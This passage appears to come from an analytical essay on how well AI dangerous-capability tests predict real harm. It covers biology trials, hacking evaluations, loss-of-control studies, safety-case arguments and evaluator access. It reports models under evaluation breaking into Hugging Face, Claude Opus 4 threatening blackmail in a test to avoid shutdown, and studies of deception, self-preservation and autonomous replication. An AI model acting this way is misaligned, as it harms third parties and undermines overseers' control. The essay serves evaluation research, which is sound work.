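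The transcripts show that models often gave incorrect advice at this stage. So part of what looked like a gap between knowledge and manual skill was a gap in the models' knowledge that the written tests had missed. One other test, by AISI, had found a similar weakness. AISI asked models with search and analysis tools to design plasmids, and found that they could retrieve the right sequences but struggled to complete a design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. This is only one match, but here the test that resembled the work was a better guide than the question sets on which models beat PhDs.

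Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with poorly written prompts. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. That seems likely, but it is another prediction of laboratory results based on the quality of written advice, and the last one was too high. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models.

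According to Transformer, AISI's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have access to models. This doesn't contradict the trial, because more than half of the internet group also succeeded at cell culture, which people had expected to be difficult. A model's effect is the difference between the success rates with and without it. AISI says it hopes to release more of its laboratory results.

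### The trial is also a small suite

The trial is too narrow to be the standard for judging the written tests, because it covers only five procedures in one laboratory with one type of virus. The "typical task" estimate treats those five as a sample from all the tasks in this kind of work, just as Clark asked psychologists to treat their words as a sample. But Active Site chose the tasks by judgement, and five tasks provide very little information about how much the benefit varies between tasks. The interval for a new task, 0.74 to 2.62, is only slightly wider than the interval for the three core tasks, 0.69 to 2.35. It would probably be wider if the team had been able to measure that variation well.

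The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, simplified the cloning, and didn't require participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. But participants couldn't work for longer than eight weeks, study at home, ask friends for help or join people with other skills, as a real attacker could. An attacker might also automate some of the handwork. In the robot test by Liu and colleagues, a model of the same generation wrote working programs for DNA assembly. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, partly for this reason.

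One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. He also points out that this one addresses a single threat model, novices doing work they couldn't otherwise do. It doesn't cover teams of experts attempting something new, which would be harder to test because experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

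Laboratory trials are also slow. This one took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out in that time. It was not unusually expensive, at $1.9 million compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The METR post proposes running one about every six months and using it to check the cheaper tests that developers apply to each model in between. Two or three such checks could start to show whether a given rise in a written score goes with a rise in laboratory success. There is only one laboratory result so far, which is not enough to estimate that relationship.

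Comparisons between the existing numbers need care for the same reason. The 4.16 is a ratio of accuracies on computer tasks, the 4.7 is a ratio of odds for a written plan, and the 1.42 is a ratio of success rates in laboratory work. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly, and want future studies to measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. Even so, the overall pattern is that models gave novices a large, clear advantage on computer tasks and written plans, and a small, uncertain one in the laboratory.

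### Real break-ins and hacking tests

Scores on hacking tests rose just as quickly. AISI sorts its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. On average, models completed just over 10% of the apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. During 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. The length of task that models can complete unaided doubled about every eight months, based on experts' estimates of how long the tasks take people. AISI says its evaluations don't capture every factor that affects real-world impact and may generally underestimate the most a model can do.

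Nobody has run, or should run, a randomised trial in which models attack real companies, so the evidence of what models do outside tests comes from accidents, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by models under evaluation at OpenAI.

Such an incident is stronger evidence of capability than any test result. The designers of a replica network decide what flaws it contains and make sure that a solution exists. Nobody had done that for Hugging Face, whose systems were in everyday use. One success shows that these models can break into a working technology company, though not how often they would succeed.

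An incident is much poorer evidence about whether the tests are accurate. Suppose a suite gives a model a 30% success rate on replica networks, and the model later breaks into one real company. One success in three attempts would roughly match the suite's estimate, but one in 300 would mean the suite overstated the real rate about ninetyfold. The news would be the same in both cases, because failed attempts rarely make the news and many go unnoticed. Incidents are also found only where somebody investigates, so a developer that keeps careful logs may report more of them than one with more dangerous models and poorer logs.

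Real incidents can reveal that a test underestimated a model, but they can almost never reveal that a test overestimated one. If a suite had indicated that a model couldn't get into a defended network, a break-in by that model would show that the suite was wrong. But if a suite indicates that the model can get in, a year without break-ins doesn't show that the suite is wrong, since perhaps nobody tried.

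An agent in an internal evaluation may also have more computing power and weaker safeguards than a customer would get, and its instructions may encourage it to attack. In the insider example, the state is worried about a utility employee using a released model. The Hugging Face incident involved no insider, and Hugging Face is a technology company with different systems from a utility's. The incident should make the state less willing to believe a clean result on a replica, but the state can't infer from it whether the rate for its own utilities is 1% or 50%.

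Incidents would be more informative if the developer recorded every outside system its agents tried to reach, whether or not they succeeded, and compared the success rate with the model's earlier test scores. The targets would not be a random sample, but the records would include the number of attempts, which reports of a break-in usually lack.

### AI research

Evaluators mostly use programming tasks to test the abilities that would let a model speed up AI research. According to AISI, the best models in late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 the best models completed more than 40%. METR's time horizons show the same trend on longer tasks.

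Besides checking that a change works, the people who maintain a software project consider whether it is readable, whether it fits the rest of the code, and whether they are willing to look after it for years. Automatic tests check none of these things, so maintainers might reject many repairs that pass. They might also accept some that fail, since the audits of SWE-bench found that some correct work failed the tests. We can't tell from the pass rate alone which effect is larger.

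The contrast is sharper for research than for repairs. Claude Opus 4.5 scored a corrected 95% at reproducing published results on CORE-Bench, yet METR's staff found no use for any of the AI evaluations that models designed. A program can check a reproduced result against a known answer, but the value of a new evaluation depends on whether the people who need it find it useful. One group of judges and one kind of assignment can't establish the size of this gap, and the models in the two cases may not be comparable. But its direction is what we would expect if scores mainly reflect the part of research that can be scored.

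METR observes that many of the first large trials in more realistic settings, in fields from AI research and development to persuasion, gave less clear-cut evidence of capability than the benchmarks had. The biology trial fits this pattern. These results don't show that benchmarks always overstate what models can do, because researchers are more likely to pay for a trial when benchmark scores already look alarming.

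### Loss of control, where there is no outcome to compare

For some dangerous capabilities, there are no trials or incidents to compare the scores with. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Some studies cover several properties, so there are 25 study-property pairs.

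Three of the authors rated each pair for three kinds of validity and settled disagreements by majority vote. Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient".

| Kind of validity | What the raters asked | Reasonable | Caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Does the study measure the property itself, and not something like memorisation? | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content | Does it cover the whole property? | 1 | 24 | 0 |
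| External | Do the results carry over to real use? | 0 | 24 | 1 |

A single "insufficient" rating made a study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, two or more "reasonable" ratings made the property "highly plausible" if the study found it and "highly implausible" if it didn't. With fewer "reasonable" ratings, the grade was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities.

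Only one study earned the strongest grade, for showing that the models it tested lacked situational awareness, the ability to know and use facts about themselves and their circumstances. Of the remaining study-property pairs, sixteen were weak evidence that the property was present, four were weak evidence that it was absent, and four were speculative. Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible".

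The rubric requires only two good ratings out of three for its top grade, so a study can get that grade without any strong reason to think its results hold outside the test. The situational-awareness study got the top grade with a "caution" for external validity.

It also shows how quickly a good result can go out of date. The review covers models available up to mid-2025. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised the BrowseComp benchmark from its questions. That was a different model, so the older result may well have been correct for the systems tested. But anyone who relied on that result, which came from the best-rated study in the collection, as evidence about the next generation would have been misled.

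Autonomous replication is the property closest to the 12 tasks METR started with in 2023, and the two studies of it reached different conclusions. One tested many component skills separately and concluded that models fell short, while the other tested a few integrated scenarios and reported that models could replicate. The second study didn't cover the full process under realistic conditions. Uuk and colleagues therefore call the evidence speculative. Success on AISI's simplified replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but AISI had seen no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. None of these results show how a model would do against a cloud company trying to shut it down.

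The ratings depend on how strict the raters are. Uuk and colleagues estimate that stricter raters would have called the evidence speculative for six of the eight properties, while more generous ones could have rated agency and strategic deception "highly plausible". The raters could also see assessments written by AI models, so their judgements were not fully independent. The team gave priority to studies that had influenced the debate, which tend to report striking positive findings, so the lack of strong positive evidence is more informative.

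The framework they adapted also includes criterion validity, which is agreement with an established standard. They left it out because no such standard exists for any of these properties. For the most dangerous properties, they suspect there may never be a responsible way to get evidence with high external validity, since a realistic replication test would require letting a model loose on the internet.

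### Which way the tests erred

Written biology tests led people to overestimate how much mid-2025 models would help novices. The scores may have accurately measured what the models could answer, but people were wrong to infer from them how much the models would help a novice do laboratory work. It is unknown whether the tests overstate or understate the help that models give to experts and organised groups, or the help that 2026 models give.

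The known real-world evidence on hacking is mainly a reason to distrust low scores, because it comes from incidents, which can show that a test understated the danger but not that it overstated it. Biology has a trial with a control group, which can show that a test overstated the danger. The impression that biology tests exaggerate the danger and hacking tests don't may therefore come as much from the kind of evidence each field can collect as from the tests themselves.

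In AI research, scores on tasks with fixed answers seem to overstate how useful models are on open-ended work, though very few comparisons support this. For loss of control, nobody can say whether the tests overstate or understate the risk. Artificial scenarios that push a model towards deception could make it look worse than it is, while a model that recognises the test could make itself look better, and there is no outcome to measure either effect against.

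## What may a decision rest on when the suite is small?

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before a laboratory trial or an incident can show whether their tests were right. If the model did badly on the tests, they can use an inability argument, which claims that the model couldn't cause the harm even if nobody restricted its use. Developers often leave the steps of this argument unstated. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set them out as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Goemans and colleagues worked out a version for cyberattacks. In simplified form, the argument is:

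1. The threat models cover the ways in which the model could contribute to the harm.
2. Any model able to contribute in those ways could also do the test tasks.
3. The evaluators brought out the model's best performance on the tasks.
4. The model failed the tasks.
5. Therefore, the model can't contribute to the harm.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. If each has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, there is a 66% chance that they all are. This is the chance that the argument gives a good reason to think the model is safe. The chance that the model is safe may be higher, because it might be harmless even if a premise is false.

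### How a small suite weakens the premises

No team can test every route to harm, so Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest ones. If a model can't help a technical non-expert find flaws in critical infrastructure, it probably can't help with anything harder. This suits a small suite, but it depends on designers knowing what is easiest for a model, which they often misjudge. In the insider example, the team tests only movement through a network. A model that fails that test might still write a phishing email good enough to get an outsider in.

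Goemans and colleagues accept that nobody may be able to write tests for kinds of attack that don't exist yet. They suggest watching for new attacks after release and taking the model offline if necessary. But they warn that the harm may come too fast, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

The premise that a capable model could do the tasks is false if a task contains an obstacle that real attackers don't face. If all the tasks run on a single replica network, one such obstacle can affect every task. Goemans and colleagues also warn that evaluators may choose tasks that the model does badly on, which is easier in a small suite. In a suite of five, swapping two tasks can lower a score from 40% to 0%, while the same drop in a suite of 100 would take 40 swaps.

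Evaluators find it especially hard to show that they have found the model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart give an example involving buffer overflows, the kind of flaw in the message-server puzzle. GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited 5% of the flaws in one benchmark. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

Clymer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. If the model still fails, it probably can't do the tasks the way the people did, though it might succeed with a strategy nobody demonstrated. A team with five tasks also has little material for such training.

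The argument holds only if the model fails on tasks of this kind in general, not just on the ones tested, and five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%. Clymer and colleagues add that the model must stay incapable for as long as people use it, although users will build better scaffolds and may retrain it if its weights are public. They therefore want developers to demonstrate a margin of safety by testing easier versions of each task. A model that can't find a flaw even when told which file contains it is further from having the dangerous capability than one that finds the flaw but can't exploit it.

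### Ruling out and ruling in

The inability argument holds only if every model that could cause the harm could also do the tasks, so the tasks must be no harder than causing the harm. Many harmless models may be able to do them too. Passing shows that a model is dangerous only if every model able to do the tasks could cause the harm, so the tasks must demand everything that causing the harm demands.

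| Task for the insider example | If the model fails | If the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Use a supplied password to run a program on a second, undefended machine | Good evidence that it can't carry out the attack | Almost no evidence that it can |
| Cross an unfamiliar, defended replica and wipe a server, without hints | Weak evidence, since another operator may have weaker defences | Good evidence that it could attack networks like this one |

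A single task could both rule out and confirm a dangerous capability only if it were exactly as demanding as the real attack, and a task that realistic is usually too expensive or dangerous to run. A team with six tasks may therefore have only three for each purpose. If the model fails all three rule-out tasks, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still 63%.

Clymer and colleagues are too optimistic about some of their own examples when they write that developers can easily show that a model has a dangerous capability by having it pass an array of proxy tasks. One example is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, as a proxy for surviving and replicating on the internet. A model that can't open an account probably can't support itself online, but one that can may still be unable to earn enough to pay for its servers.

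McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, give the example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting that is much better for ruling out expert-level skill than for establishing it. Novices with a science education score 60% on the test. Answering the questions is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that it has the skill, so the model needs further testing.

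Such a test still needs enough questions. A model with a true success rate of 65% would score below 60% about a fifth of the time on 48 questions, but only about 1% of the time on 500.

Having few rule-in tasks also makes danger easy to miss. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put all dangers on one scale and estimate a model's level from the most dangerous test it passes. If the tests have the same sensitivity r at every level, then

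chance of detecting that a model has crossed a threshold = 1 − e^(−r × levels past the threshold)

and the estimate is too low by about 1/r levels on average. With r = 0.5, evaluators would miss a model one level past the threshold 61% of the time, and the average estimate would be two levels too low. With r = 2, they would miss it 14% of the time, and the estimate would be half a level too low. In this model, estimates are never too high, because Bova and colleagues assume that an AI system always fails tests above its true level. That assumption suits only tasks that can rule a capability in.

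### When models pass the rule-out tasks

Once a model passes the rule-out tasks, its developer can no longer make an inability argument, but the result doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. The developer can then treat the model as dangerous and rely on safeguards, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, deploying it with stricter safeguards because the company could not rule out that the model had reached the level of biological risk that called for them (*System card*, 2025).

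Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, explains the two thresholds Anthropic now uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model has reached CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has reached CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

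Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5, but the case for releasing it differs between the thresholds. For known weapons, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as capable, so the case depends on its biological safeguards. For novel weapons, Anthropic also argues that the model lacks the necessary capability. It says Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered "disqualifying" for CB-2. These weaknesses limit the model's ability to substitute for scarce experts.

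An argument from a model's weaknesses can properly rule out a capability, provided replacing an expert requires the missing skills and users can't make up for them. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the weaknesses Anthropic cited for that earlier model were unproductive checking of its own work and over-engineering. Better instructions or scaffolding might correct such habits, so this argument also depends on elicitation.

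Anthropic has compared new models with earlier ones in several releases. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic also found Claude Sonnet 5 less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation of AI research, and judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5.

Such comparisons are sensible when the new model is clearly weaker and the earlier judgement was sound. But a mistake about the earlier model carries over to the new one, and small improvements can add up. Suppose each of four new models is 4 percentage points better than the one before, and the suite can't detect differences below 5 points. No comparison will show a clear change, although the total gain is 16 points. Comparing each model with the same reference model avoids this problem.

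Comparing a new model with an earlier one doesn't help if both score near 100%. For Opus 5, thezvi accepts the reasoning from earlier models but objects that the autonomy tests are "fully saturated" and that Anthropic is relying on "vibes". The threshold can also change between releases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updates the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so "below the threshold" may mean different things before and after the update.

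For AI research, Anthropic also looks at an outcome, the pace of development. It says its internal measures don't show that AI has produced a sustained doubling of that pace. This approach avoids the question of whether test tasks resemble research, but it can reveal an acceleration only after the acceleration has begun.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Meta's model with other open models and concludes that releasing its weights for anyone to download is unlikely to increase risk beyond that from existing open models. Meta lists construct validity among the limitations and says that its biology suite, which tests knowledge and experimental design, is "not comprehensive across all capabilities that could be enabling in real-world use". In the hacking tests, each model had ten attempts at every task, with these results.

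| Test | Code World Model | Three comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench puzzles solved, out of 40 | 10 | 7 to 11 |
| Practice machines fully compromised, out of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Private exploitation tasks solved, out of 12 | 1 | 1 to 2 |

These results fit Meta's conclusion, but they don't rule out a moderate difference, since solving 10 of 40 puzzles gives a 95% interval of about 14 to 40% for the true solve rate. Meta also didn't retrain the model to remove its safety training or strengthen harmful skills, because it assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. That is a strong assumption about a model that anyone can download and retrain. Comparing new models with what is already available has a long-term drawback, because each open release can raise the baseline for the next one.

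### What readers and outside evaluators need

Outsiders can judge these arguments only if developers publish enough detail. McCaslin and colleagues propose STREAM, a standard with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. The criteria cover the test's relevance to a threat, its construction, elicitation, the model's results, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of the results.

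For a small suite, the most useful criteria cover which scores would rule the capability in or out and whether the developer chose them before running the test. Others cover the number of test items, the uncertainty in the results, and what evidence would overturn the conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, which then provides a statement for the report.

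STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report can meet every criterion and still describe a badly flawed test. The number of items can also be misleading, because ten tasks on one replica network count as ten items. A report on a small suite should also give the number of separate reference cases and list those the team used for tuning.

Outside evaluators need access, information and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for all three to be "appropriate". According to Charnock and colleagues, this may mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes, but the code doesn't specify what each involves.

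They propose three levels of access that they believe match these terms. At the lowest level, evaluators can only query the model and see its outputs. The middle level adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. The highest level gives evaluators full access to the model's internals and lets them fine-tune it. Evaluators who can only query a model can't do the fine-tuning that Clymer and colleagues recommend for an inability argument.

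Evaluators also need privacy to keep their held-out test sets intact, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. This matters especially for small suites, because a team with only three held-out networks can't easily replace them if the developer sees them.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks AI companies to host evaluators who keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. For Opus 5.5, METR worked unpaid and signed off on the final summary, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft. A reader replying to the post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* rejects criticism based on evaluators' personal ties to developers, but takes more seriously the concern that evaluators fear losing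 access if they speak out.

The letter also asks companies to host several evaluation organisations and let them report where their conclusions differ. If these organisations design their tests separately, they would add reference cases from different designers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. For an inability argument, they could examine each premise instead of just rerunning the tests.

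The timing of outside tests matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least quarterly.

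### Is a weak suite better than none?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish a minimum level of capability but not a maximum, so they shouldn't be the main way to ensure that AI systems are safe. Goemans and colleagues expect even an imperfect safety case to make reasoning more rigorous and reveal where people disagree. Both views can be right, because the value of a weak suite depends on what developers would do without it.

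Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and each dangerous model would succeed on 10% of networks. The team tests every model once on each of five randomly drawn networks, and no harmless model succeeds. On average, the tests will catch about 8 of the dangerous models and miss 12. A model that fails on all five networks therefore still has a 13% chance of being dangerous, down from 20% before testing.

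| Policy | Dangerous models released without safeguards | Harmless models released with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| No tests and no safeguards | 20 | 0 |
| Safeguards only for models that succeed on a test | 12 | 0 |
| Safeguards for every model | 0 | 80 |

The tests make releases safer if the developer would otherwise have used no safeguards. If the developer would otherwise have used safeguards for every model, replacing them with the tests makes releases more dangerous, though it also avoids the cost and restrictions of safeguards on harmless models.

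Governments face the same question. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a document that six AI companies signed in September. It included a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and signalled that there would be no government regulation for now. In the same report, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it is very difficult to ensure that results are very informative outside the tested settings. If governments rely on evaluations instead of rules, evaluations that wrongly find no danger will do more harm.

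A good release decision isn't evidence that the suite behind it was good. In *GPT 5.5*, written after OpenAI released that model, thezvi was not confident that OpenAI's tests would detect new dangerous capabilities, but still thought major new risks unlikely, partly because of how people were reacting to the model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but warned that Anthropic's evaluation process "is breaking down".

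Weak tests can also cause unjustified alarm. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail a fictional user who planned to shut it down. Most coverage failed to emphasise that the researchers had tried to make the model do this. UK AISI later criticised many such tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Researchers who run such tests reply that extreme examples help identify real dangers. These tests concern a model's inclinations, but people can make the same mistake with a capability test by treating success on an easy task as proof of danger.

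A clean result on a small suite can support a decision that the developer can reverse, such as giving a limited group access while watching for misuse. It is much weaker support for publishing the model's weights, which the developer can't undo. The model's success on a realistic rule-in task is reason enough to add safeguards, even if the team has only one such task.
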